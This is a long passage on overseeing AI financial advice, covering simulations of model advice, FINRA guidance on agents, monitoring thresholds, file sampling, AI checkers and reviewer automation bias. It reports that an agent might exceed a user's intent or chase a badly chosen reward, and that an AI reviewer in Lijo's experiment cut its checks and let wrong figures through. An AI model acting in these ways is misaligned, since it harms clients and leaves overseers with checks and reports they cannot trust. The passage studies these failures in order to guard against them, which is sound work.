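A recommendation that looks reasonable today can harm a client who follows similar advice for decades. Choukhmane and colleagues looked for such harm by comparing GPT-5.2's advice with life-cycle theory, the branch of economics on how people should spread spending and risk over their lives.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people who started at 22 with no wealth and retired at 65. Each year, they assigned every simulated person a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and job status, changing the figures to fit, and the person followed the resulting advice. Chance then determined pay, job losses and market returns. The researchers also calculated the best choices under the theory for people with the same luck.

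Some gaps between the model's advice and the theory were large. After a job loss, the model advised cutting spending by roughly half, about as much as income had fallen. Under the theory, spending barely fell, because people drew on their savings. In retirement, more than 98 per cent of the model's recommended withdrawals were at most 4 per cent of the person's wealth, a popular rule of thumb, while the theory almost always called for more.

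The researchers also estimated which preferences would make the advice optimal. The risk aversion was ordinary, at 5.3. The discount factor, which is the weight a person gives to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, was 1.034. Economists usually expect it to be below 1, since most people would rather not wait. It fell to 0.990 with the researchers' structured prompt.

A departure from theory isn't necessarily an error. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that high saving targets may help people who tend to fall short of them, and some clients want to leave money to their children. The advice after a job loss is harder to defend, because it tells people to cut spending when they have savings meant to cover it.

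A firm could run its own service through the same simulation to find faults that build up over time. The model's failure to rebalance would matter less to a provider like Ruth's, whose software rebalances automatically. But the simulation leaves out borrowing, insurance and housing, so a service could score well and still overlook credit card debt at 21 per cent interest.

### FINRA's guidance on language models and agents

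American brokers have newer guidance than RG 255. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, advises firms to consider testing a model's privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, and to monitor prompts and responses once the service is live. It suggests that firms store those prompts and responses, track which version of the model they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this is much more specific than the previous year's advice on monitoring. FINRA published the 2026 report on 9 December 2025 and had not published a 2027 edition by early December 2026, so one may be close.

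Logs matter because a firm can't reliably recreate a language model's answer. Suppose Ruth complains that a chatbot told her to put all $80,000 into shares. The firm can ask the question again, but the reply may differ from the one she received. If the log contains the original prompt, the reply and the model version, staff can see what happened. The log will also hold her bank balances and perhaps her worries about her job, so it needs access control.

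FINRA also covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks for a user without following predefined rules. One risk is that an agent acts without human approval and goes beyond what the user intended. If Ruth tells an agent to "sort out my credit card", it might sell $9,000 of her share fund and leave her with a tax bill when she wanted a repayment plan. Another risk is a badly chosen reward. If a firm trains an agent to increase the amount that clients invest, the agent may steer Ruth away from repaying the card. Long chains of steps can also make it hard to trace why an agent acted.

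FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, record its actions, restrict what it can do and decide where a person must be involved, but it sets no thresholds. A cautious firm could let an agent look up information and draft instructions, but require a person to approve any sale, withdrawal or pension transfer. If the firm allows small trades without approval, it needs a limit for the whole service as well as for each client. A cap of $1,000 per client per day would still allow $20 million of mistaken trades a day across 20,000 accounts.

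*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive, lists six kinds of agent that brokerage firms have begun to explore, including agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert adds that the list creates no new requirements. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said at a Bloomberg conference on AI in finance that firms' supervisory duties "don't change because of AI" and that firms need accountable people who look at the results.

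FINRA oversees brokers, so its guidance doesn't formally cover an adviser registered with the SEC, such as M1 Advisor. Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) suggests that voluntary guidance may still become a standard for judging firms. It suggests the same about a framework of 230 control objectives, which a partnership with the US Treasury published after input from more than 100 financial institutions.

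Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and weak practice on 19 October 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms assumed their AI's output was clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood it. Another firm tested AI-revised replies to complaints on a sample of consumers before using them. An advice firm could test its explanations in the same way, for example by asking Ruth what "moderate" means and how much she could lose.

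### Watching the live service

No test plan covers everything that clients will type, so the firm has to keep measuring after release. Useful figures include the proportion of clients in each risk group, the average holding of shares in each group, the referral rate, the number of trades per hour and how often advisers override a recommendation. The firm should calculate these separately for men and women and for different age groups, because an overall average can stay the same while the figures for two groups diverge.

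A firm that uses a language model should also count how often the model uses its tools. When Ross and Lo only made web search available, the model used it for none of the clients. Encouraging the model to search raised the figure to 0.7 per cent, and explicitly requiring it to search raised the figure to 99.9 per cent. A firm could therefore assume that its chatbot looks up current interest rates when it does so for almost no clients.

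An alarm needs a threshold that separates real change from chance. Suppose a service advises 1,000 clients a week and normally refers 12 per cent of them to a person. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0103

or about one percentage point. An alarm set at three standard deviations sounds when the rate falls below about 9 per cent or rises above 15. For one figure, chance alone would trigger it about once in 370 weeks. A firm that tracks 20 unrelated figures would get a false alarm every four or five months. At two standard deviations it would get nearly one a week, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

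The wider threshold misses small faults. If an error raises the referral rate from 12 to 13 per cent, the weekly alarm will probably not go off. Over 12 weeks, however, the firm sees 12,000 clients and the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.3 points, so a rise of one point stands out. A weekly check for sudden failures and a quarterly check for slow drift are both worth running.

A firm can detect a change in a supplier's model by putting the same 50 invented clients through the service every night. If each client's recommended holding of shares varies by 6.5 percentage points from run to run, the average of all 50 varies by only about 0.9 points. An update that moved that average by three points would probably show up the next morning.

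All these alarms detect change, so they can't find a fault that was there from the start, such as the missing question about debt. A person has to read the advice itself to find that kind of fault.

Under RG 255, firms should be able to suspend advice after a serious error, but the guide doesn't specify who should make the decision. The person on duty should be able to halt new recommendations without asking a manager, and that person's pay should not depend on sales. If the service advises 200 clients a day, a needless one-day halt makes 200 people wait until tomorrow, but if staff spend a day looking for a manager, 200 more people may get bad advice. Restarting should require approval from a second person who has seen both the cause of the error and the repair.

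The firm also needs separate switches for recommendations, automatic trades and withdrawals. Ruth can usually wait a few days for her portfolio to be rebalanced, but after losing her job she may need her money that week. Outside working hours, the software can stop itself and page the person on call when it crosses a fixed limit, such as a number of trades per hour far above the firm's previous highest.

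## Reviewing a sample of the advice clients received

ASIC also expects a suitably qualified person to review a sample of the advice for compliance with the law, because alarms miss faults that were there from the start. A Bahraini rule, *DA-2 Algorithm Governance*, requires such sampling.

### Reading one file

ASIC says a review should not be a "tick-a-box" exercise. It expects reviewers to assess all the information, look for more where necessary and use their judgement, but it doesn't set out the steps. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets out steps in its *Instructions for Investment Advice Assessment Tool (IAAT)*, written for its own staff who assess files from investment advisers. These instructions suit automated advice just as well.

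The assessor first reconstructs the client's position at the time of the advice, with page references. The template covers what an adviser ought to know, whether or not the firm's questionnaire included it. It has a space for debts, with a note in the instructions about the possible conflict between paying off expensive debt and investing. In Ruth's file that space would be empty, so the assessor should ask why. A firm that offers limited advice may collect less information, so the assessor has to judge whether the missing fact mattered, as it did in Ruth's case because her debt carried 21 per cent interest.

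The assessor then judges the recommendation by what a competent firm should have known at the time. The advice isn't bad just because shares fall by 30 per cent in the month after Ruth invests. Her signature on a form doesn't prove that she understood the risk. The template generates a suggested rating, and the assessor decides whether it is right.

Next, the reviewer compares the recommendation with the explanation Ruth received. If the reviewer looks up her two marks, they will see that neither is "moderate".

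Finally, the reviewer records a reason for the judgement. The FCA wants enough detail for another assessor to form a view without going back to the file. A note such as "Half her savings in shares, ability to bear loss 2 out of 10, no record of debts" shows the firm what to investigate, while "unsuitable" alone does not.

The firm should also keep a copy of the file as the reviewer saw it, or nobody can check the reviewer's work later. ASIC's *Financial advice* (2017) examined ten advice firms owned by large Australian financial institutions and found that eight did not routinely keep such copies. Some auditors told advisers to amend incomplete files, in some cases up to a year after the advice.

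### How many files to read

Let p be the share of recommendations with a serious fault, and d the detection rate, which is the chance that a reviewer recognises a faulty recommendation as faulty. A randomly chosen file reveals a fault with probability p × d and reveals nothing with probability 1 − p × d. The chance that n files all reveal nothing is (1 − p × d)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

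1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

This table shows the result for a sample of 300 files from a service with 100,000 clients.

| Fault rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Clients with faulty advice | Chance of finding at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 26% |

In the last case, 100 people have received faulty advice, but the firm will probably find no faults, even if its reviewers catch every one in the files they read. With one file in 1,000 faulty, the firm must review about 3,000 files to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At half an hour each, that takes 1,500 hours. If reviewers catch only half the faults, the firm must review about 6,000 files.

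A sample in which reviewers find no faults is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When n reviews find nothing, p × d could plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 1 per cent for 300 files. If d is 0.5, the true fault rate, p, could be as high as 2 per cent, or 2,000 clients.

The best evidence on d, the chance that a reviewer detects a fault in a faulty file, comes from ASIC's 2017 study of human financial advisers. ASIC reviewed 160 files that the firms had already audited and found faults in 131. The firms' auditors had recorded a breach in 19 of those, commented on a problem without calling it a breach in 72, and noticed nothing in 40. That puts d at about 0.7 if a comment counts as detection and about 0.15 if only a recorded breach does. If 1 per cent of files are faulty and 300 are reviewed, the chance of finding at least one fault is 88 per cent with the higher value of d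 and 36 per cent with the lower. ASIC deliberately chose files with both high and low audit ratings, so these detection rates may not hold for ordinary files.

### Which files to read

In a random sample, every file has the same chance of being selected. A risk-based sample consists mainly of files with warning signs, such as changed answers or an unusually large investment. A stratified sample includes a set number of clients from each of several groups.

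Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 clients have a warning sign, and 4 per cent of them received faulty advice. Among the other 95,000, the rate is 0.4 per cent. That makes 200 faults in the first group and 380 in the second, or 0.58 per cent overall. Reviewers who caught every fault would find, on average, about two in a random sample of 300 files and 12 in a sample of 300 files with warning signs.

The risk-based sample finds more faults to repair, but it can't show how common faults are. If the firm applied the sample's 4 per cent fault rate to all its clients, it would expect 4,000 faulty recommendations instead of 580. The sample would also miss the 380 faults among clients without a warning sign. *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, makes the same distinction. Examiners can use a sample chosen by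 judgement to inform their conclusions, but only a statistical sample supports an inference about everything under review.

A firm can get much of both benefits by stratifying the sample and weighting the results. If it reads 200 of the 5,000 files with warning signs, each represents 25 clients. If it reads 100 of the other 95,000, each represents 950. Eight faults in the first group and one in the second would give an estimate of 8 × 25 + 1 × 950 = 1,150 faulty recommendations. The random sample of ordinary files must not be too small, because a single fault there accounts for 950 of the 1,150.

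*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined form of sampling, which Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate how often users see banned content. A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, but Pinterest never uses it to decide whether an item breaks the rules. Every item has some chance of being chosen, and the estimate gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen.

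Reviewing randomly chosen files also protects a firm whose warning signs don't work. In ASIC's 2017 study, some of the advisers had past compliance concerns and others were chosen at random. ASIC saw no difference between the two groups in how often they broke the rules or how they broke them.

Stratifying also helps after a change to the software. ASIC expects frequent reviews when a service starts and closer scrutiny whenever an algorithm changes. Suppose a service advises 1,000 clients a week and introduced a debt rule last week. A random sample of 300 files from the past year would contain only about six that the rule could have affected, so the firm should sample last week's advice separately.

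### Measuring what reviewers miss

In double review, two people assess the same file. In an FCA tool for assessing advice files, the second reviewer records whether they agree with the first and why. This helps correct mistakes, but a second reviewer who knows the first verdict may be inclined to agree with it. To measure how often reviewers miss faults, the firm should hide the first verdict from the second reviewer.

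Suppose Ana finds 12 faulty files, Ben finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Ana caught 8 of Ben's 10, which suggests she catches 80% of faulty files. If their mistakes are independent, the likely total is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15. Together they found 14, so they probably both missed one. The estimate is too low if they overlook the same things. For example, if neither asks about debt, files like Ruth's appear on neither list.

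Planted faults avoid that problem, at least for kinds of fault the firm already knows about. Someone prepares files with known faults and mixes them with real ones, without telling the reviewers which are which. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted faults, d is about 0.7, but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.82. The firm should report the result for each kind of fault, because reviewers may catch every wrong fee but hardly any missing debts. Invented faults are probably more obvious than real ones, so the firm should base some on past complaints. It also needs to remove the planted files before calculating its real fault rate.

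Reviewers raise false alarms too. If f is the share of sound recommendations they wrongly call faulty, the share of files they flag is

q = p × d + (1 − p) × f

and the true fault rate is therefore

p = (q − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose reviewers flag 3 per cent of a random sample and catch 70 per cent of the faulty files (d = 0.7). If they never flag a sound file, the true fault rate is 4.3 per cent. If they wrongly flag 1 per cent of sound files (f = 0.01), it is 2.9 per cent, and if they wrongly flag 2 per cent, it is 1.5 per cent. Small errors in f matter most when faults are rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1 per cent of items are faulty, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all flags wrong. An advice firm can remove most false alarms by having a senior reviewer recheck every flagged file, since there won't be many, but this won't find the faults that the first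 reviewers missed.

The corrected estimate also becomes unstable when the checker barely separates good cases from bad, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. With q at 3 per cent and f at 1 per cent, the implied fault rate is 14 per cent if d is 0.15 and 22 per cent if d is 0.10. A firm with reviewers this weak should improve its reviews before it relies on the estimate.

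### One bad rule or many scattered errors

Suppose the mistyped debt rule, with $20,000 in place of $2,000, causes 3 per cent of clients to get bad advice. A sample of 300 files will contain about nine of their files. A reviewer who misses the problem in the first has several more chances to see that clients with large card debts are getting fund recommendations. Once someone notices the pattern, the firm can search its records for every client the rule affected.

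Suppose a language model also gives bad advice to 3 per cent of clients, but in 30 unrelated ways, each affecting 0.1 per cent. A reviewer who catches every error in a sample of 300 files has only a 26 per cent chance of seeing any particular kind. On average, the reviewer will find about eight of the 30 kinds and miss the other 22. After finding one bad reply, the firm still won't know which other clients received one, because there may be no rule to search for.

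The advantage of a single bad rule disappears if reviewers don't recognise the fault. If no reviewer realises that card debt matters, they will miss the fault in all nine files.

Reviewers can't detect some scattered errors by reading a single file. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines how language models respond when a person answers a question about risk differently on different days. It cites earlier research in which stated risk tolerance affected models' advice about three times as strongly as it affected human advisers' advice. If Ruth rates her willingness to take risk at 8 on Monday and 6 on Thursday, she could receive two very different portfolios, each consistent with the answer in its file. A reviewer can catch this by running her case again with a slightly different answer.

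### Language models as first readers

Having staff read thousands of files is expensive, so a firm may use a language model to read them all and pass the suspicious ones to staff. Dobi and colleagues found that using a language model to label their samples cut the cost more than tenfold, with decisions of comparable quality. But they were checking posts against a written policy, which is easier than judging whether advice suits a client.

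*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, shows what such a first pass might cover. Its AI judge fails advice that promises guaranteed returns, pressures the client, invents facts about products or asks for passwords. It then scores whether the advice fits the client's holdings, risk level and stated concerns. These checks are useful, but Ruth's recommendation could pass them all because the material the judge reads doesn't mention her debt.

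Studies of AI judges on financial work give mixed results. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), AI judges and people preferred the same piece of personalised advice 78.7 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. That was a pilot with 15 people, and choosing the better of two answers is easier than noticing that both are unsuitable. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that an AI judge consistently gave AI-produced financial models higher scores than human experts did. A detailed scoring guide raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge's scores were still too high.

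The most detailed evidence on missed faults comes from a service that takes food and drink orders. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the service's automated quality check with a full human review of the conversations. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, which had 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 separate defects, but the check flagged none of the conversations.

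The language model inside that check wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 concerned the customer's basket or the confirmation of an order, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The developers had also never connected the model's scores to the part of the system that passed or failed a conversation. That part checked only for crashes and violations of a few fixed rules.

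An advice firm could easily repeat this mistake. A model might record that Ruth mentioned her credit card five messages earlier, but that won't help if the form has boxes only for tone and accuracy and nobody reads the comments. The firm should plant faulty files in the live service and check that each one reaches a person. Zhang and colleagues add that when a check flags nothing, the correction formula can't recover the true fault rate.

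### When the checker makes the adviser's mistakes

An AI checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the AI adviser. If both models would tell a client with $80,000 and a credit card debt at 21 per cent interest to buy funds, the checker will approve the advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect when models judged other models' answers to test questions. A judge that made the same mistake marked the wrong answer as correct, so each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

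Adding more checkers may not help much if they all miss the same faults. Suppose a service gives 100 faulty recommendations, and 50 of them have a kind of fault that every available model misses. One checker catches 80 per cent of the other 50, which is 40, and a second catches eight of the remaining ten. Together they miss 52 of the 100. If each had caught 80 per cent of all 100 and their mistakes had been independent, they would have missed only four.

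Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much AI judges' mistakes overlap when they choose the better of two chatbot replies. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, they calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five small open models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Using models from different companies barely reduced this overlap in errors. The study didn't test financial advice,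 but it gives firms good reason not to treat three matching verdicts as three separate opinions.

A check that works differently is a better supplement. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends combining AI judges in finance with fixed checks and expert review, and sending cases to an expert when the judges disagree strongly. A few lines of ordinary code could flag every client whose debt costs more than the recommended portfolio is likely to earn, and a well-written explanation would not change the result, as it can with a language model.

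Disagreement between models won't reveal the mistakes they share, so people also have to read cases on which the models agree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, did this well. Two AI judges marked 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then labelled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict, and weighted the two groups by how common they were. Judging from the published figures, the researcher rejected the judges' shared verdict in about 6 per cent of the cases where they agreed.

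An advice firm can do the same with a single AI checker. Suppose it checks 100,000 files, flags 2,000 and passes 98,000. Staff read 300 of the flagged files and find that 150 are faulty, which suggests 1,000 faulty files among all those flagged. They also read 600 of the passed files and find six faulty, which suggests another 980 among all those passed. The checker has caught only about half the faulty files. The second estimate is uncertain, because the sample is consistent with anything from about 360 to 2,100 faulty files among the 98,000, but without it the firm would have no estimate of how many the checker missed.

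Human reviewers can also miss what the software missed if they see only the facts it was given. ASIC allows reviewers to consider information beyond the file, so a firm could have them phone some of the clients in the random sample. Asking Ruth what she owes would uncover her $9,000 debt.

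## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps them

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or change a right one. The first mistake leaves Ruth paying 21 per cent on her credit card while she holds bonds. The second could happen after she clears the card, if the software correctly recommends a cautious portfolio but an adviser thinks it too timid and moves her into shares. Measures that reduce one mistake can make the other more common, so a firm has to track both.

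### Accepting faulty advice

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured both mistakes in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse gas emissions figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

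Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The extra step made workers reject fewer figures. They accepted more errors but made fewer needless changes, so accuracy was similar, at 68 per cent with the extra step and 66 per cent without it. An advice firm can create the same obstacle by accident if approval takes one click but rejection requires building a new portfolio and writing a justification, which gives a tired reviewer a reason to approve.

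Workers missed errors more from lack of knowledge than from lack of effort. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75. Extra effort won't help a reviewer who doesn't realise that Ruth's card debt matters.

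Time matters too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 10 minutes, a 30-minute review finds 95 per cent of faults and a 10-minute review finds 63 per cent, so the shorter review misses about seven times as many. The formula covers only faults that the reviewer could see in the file.

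Reviewers also tend to miss rare errors, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If 1 per cent of files are faulty, someone who reads 16 a day sees a faulty one about every six working days, and in between learns to expect sound advice. Beck and colleagues' experiment can't show this effect, because more than half the figures they scored were wrong. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so they can get worse results working with a very good AI than with a mediocre one. In his test with 181 professional recruiters, those who trusted a high-performing AI too much screened résumés less well.

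Lijo also ran an experiment on trust, with AI models rather than people as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked another model's short briefs on company results. Nine lookups in the companies' official filings were enough to check every figure in a brief. In one test, 30 per cent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer so, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that only 3 per cent were faulty, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so it missed errors because it made fewer lookups.

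The reviewer was also following the arithmetic in its instructions, which counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600. At an error rate of 3 per cent, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves an expected 18, so skipping it makes sense if the 3 per cent figure is correct. People may respond differently. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, and this had no clear effect on how workers treated the rest. The workers' general attitude to AI mattered more. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also made more needless changes.

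A reviewer who lacks information may ask the AI for help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and let them research the claims online. One group also received research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. Current models would probably give better guidance, but if an adviser asks the service's own chatbot whether Ruth's portfolio suits her, the answer still won't account for her debt.

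Fear of blame can push a reviewer toward approving advice or toward changing it. If managers question every override but no approvals, approving is safer for the reviewer. If they punish only reviewers who approved advice that later went wrong, changing anything doubtful is safer.

### Overriding sound advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About two-thirds of them saw an AI's grades for the applicants, and most of this group would have earned significantly more by following the grades every time. Yet even when one applicant was two grades ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55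 per cent of the time, and they earned no more than people without the AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that used gender and nationality as one that ignored both, so their willingness to depart from the AI's grades didn't protect applicants from discrimination.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that Chinese loan officers at a small-business lender approved in 2024. An AI recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and then a loan officer met the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of these loans. The researchers estimate that the officers' changes increased profit on 52 per cent of the loans but reduced average profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent, because a few loans went very badly.

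The officers did better when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as a son's willingness to help with the payments. They did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The lender had brought the officers in because the AI was refusing too many applicants, so the 61 per cent figure should be read with caution. The data also leave out refused applications, so they can't be used to judge whether officers were right to turn down loans the AI favoured.

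Other evidence from lending is mixed. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which most lenders' overrides either were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that an algorithm for car loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit than human underwriters, with 6.8 per cent fewer defaults, though the two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. But Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, gave half of a group of business lenders a slider for adjusting a machine's credit score, and those lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others.

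*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a field experiment with loan evaluators and an already accurate algorithm, helps to explain the difference. Lu says in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a few cases in which evaluators noticed that the algorithm's stated reasons contradicted each other. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. An adviser who changes Ruth's portfolio because she mentioned that her job is at risk has a specific reason of this kind, unlike one who changes it because they usually put 52-year-olds in 60 per cent shares.

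### How far this applies to financial advisers

People paid a small fee to take part in these experiments may be unusually willing to accept an AI's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did tasks close to their real jobs found much weaker automation bias, and all four studies that found none were of this kind.

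An adviser who checks a client's plan is closer to those experts than to the workers Beck and colleagues studied, so the rates in *Bias in the Loop* probably overstate how often advisers would accept an obvious error. But the survey compares few studies, and they differ in other ways. It also links automation bias to predictions about the future, which are a large part of retirement advice.

Experts can miss faults without any automation bias, as the auditors in ASIC's 2017 study did when they reviewed files from human advisers. There is little direct evidence on advisers who work with AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, in which 27 German bankers agreed with an AI's investment recommendations 70 per cent of the time and were about as accurate as the AI.

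Lending is a useful comparison because loan officers also handle real money and talk to clients. But a bad loan is often apparent within months, while bad investment advice can take years to recognize, so advisers have less chance to learn from their overrides. The causes of error in lending probably apply to advice too, but the percentages may not.

### What improves review

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that this reduces reliance on the AI and can make decisions more accurate. Ruth's adviser, for example, would only need to write down her most urgent need and a range for shares, such as 20 to 40 per cent. A recommendation of 50 per cent would then need an explanation. If a half-hour review costs $30, spending five more minutes on this would add $5.

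Recchia and colleagues tried a related method with 192 people and hard two-choice questions, of which GPT-4 answered 75 per cent correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but it gave no advantage across all the questions. The overall result could be worse in an advice service, where faults are rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are faulty, and a new procedure helps reviewers catch 20 more of them but also leads them to wrongly change an extra 1 per cent of the sound ones, which is 99 recommendations. The procedure then does more good than harm only if missing a fault is at least about five times as harmful as wrongly changing a sound recommendation.

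The evidence is stronger for giving reviewers access to source data. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but background information that the AI lacked did. Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that loan evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanation. For Ruth's reviewer, the useful background would be Ruth's credit record.

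Accurate error rates tell reviewers how hard to look. In Lijo's model, checking pays only when the share of faulty drafts, q, is above

q₀ = κ ÷ (c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault, c is the cost of missing one and R is the cost of repairing it, all in minutes. Above that level, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ q₀). With κ at 5, c at 600 and R at 10, q₀ is 0.85 per cent. If 30 per cent of drafts are faulty, a reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on each. One who believes the rate is 3 per cent spends about six, and lets a fault through in 8.5 per cent of drafts instead of 0.85 per cent. After counting the cost of those faults, the mistake wastes 33.5 minutes per draft. The opposite mistake, believing 30 per cent when the truth is 3, wastes only seven, although the model ignores the harm from needless overrides.

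Reviewers need the right number, even if they have been warned that the one they have is unverified. Lijo told some of the AI reviewers to treat the 3 per cent figure as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called it unverified and then checked nothing. Firms should remove figures they can't support and give separate rates for different kinds of client.

Another option is to hide the recommendation when the software's confidence in it is low. In a study of clinicians, this reduced the negative effects of automation bias overall but increased false negatives (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, 2025).

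Workload limits should reflect the difficulty of cases as well as their number. Chen and colleagues linked signs of fatigue, such as decisions made in the half-hour before dinner, to losses of about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the amount lent. They linked complexity, such as a borrower in an industry the officer didn't know, to losses of about 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. For an advice firm, this suggests that sending a divorce case to someone who has handled several may help more than an extra break. Longer reviews also have a drawback, as Beck and colleagues' slower workers missed fewer errors but made more needless changes.

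Telling reviewers which faults they missed is a sensible remedy, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues asked to know whether their decisions had been correct, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly judging loan officers on how many of their loans defaulted. After that, the officers' use of information that the AI lacked added more value and their personal ties did less harm, but complexity and fatigue did more harm. An advice firm could instead show reviewers each planted fault they missed within a week and explain how to recognise it.

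Reviewers also need freedom to override without penalty. Costello and colleagues' slider made disagreement easy, which seems to have helped. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge whether answers are right and another should correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting an answer doesn't create extra work for the reviewer. An advice firm could let a reviewer stop Ruth's recommendation with one click and a short reason, and have a colleague prepare the replacement. The firm should still check whether overrides are sound. Some people are much better at overriding than others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out what mattered in the extra information they had.

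### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose three teams each review 10,000 recommendations and override 100 of them, a rate of 1 per cent.

| Team | Faulty recommendations | Faults caught | Sound advice changed | Faults that reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

Team A reviews excellent advice well, Team B approves almost everything, including 900 faulty recommendations, and Team C changes the wrong files. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the teams apart. Setting a target for that rate would make matters worse, because Team B could meet a target of 5 per cent by changing 400 sound recommendations. Reviews can also improve without much change in the rate. When Wang and colleagues showed evaluators the algorithm's reasons, the evaluators didn't disagree with it much more often, but their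 overrides became more accurate.

To tell the teams apart, the firm needs separate results for faulty and sound files. Planting faults in some files would quickly show that Teams B and C each catch only one in ten. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict should also read a random sample of the approved files and most of the overridden ones. Checking the approved files shows how many faults get through, and checking the overridden ones would show that 90 of Team C's 100 overrides were needless.

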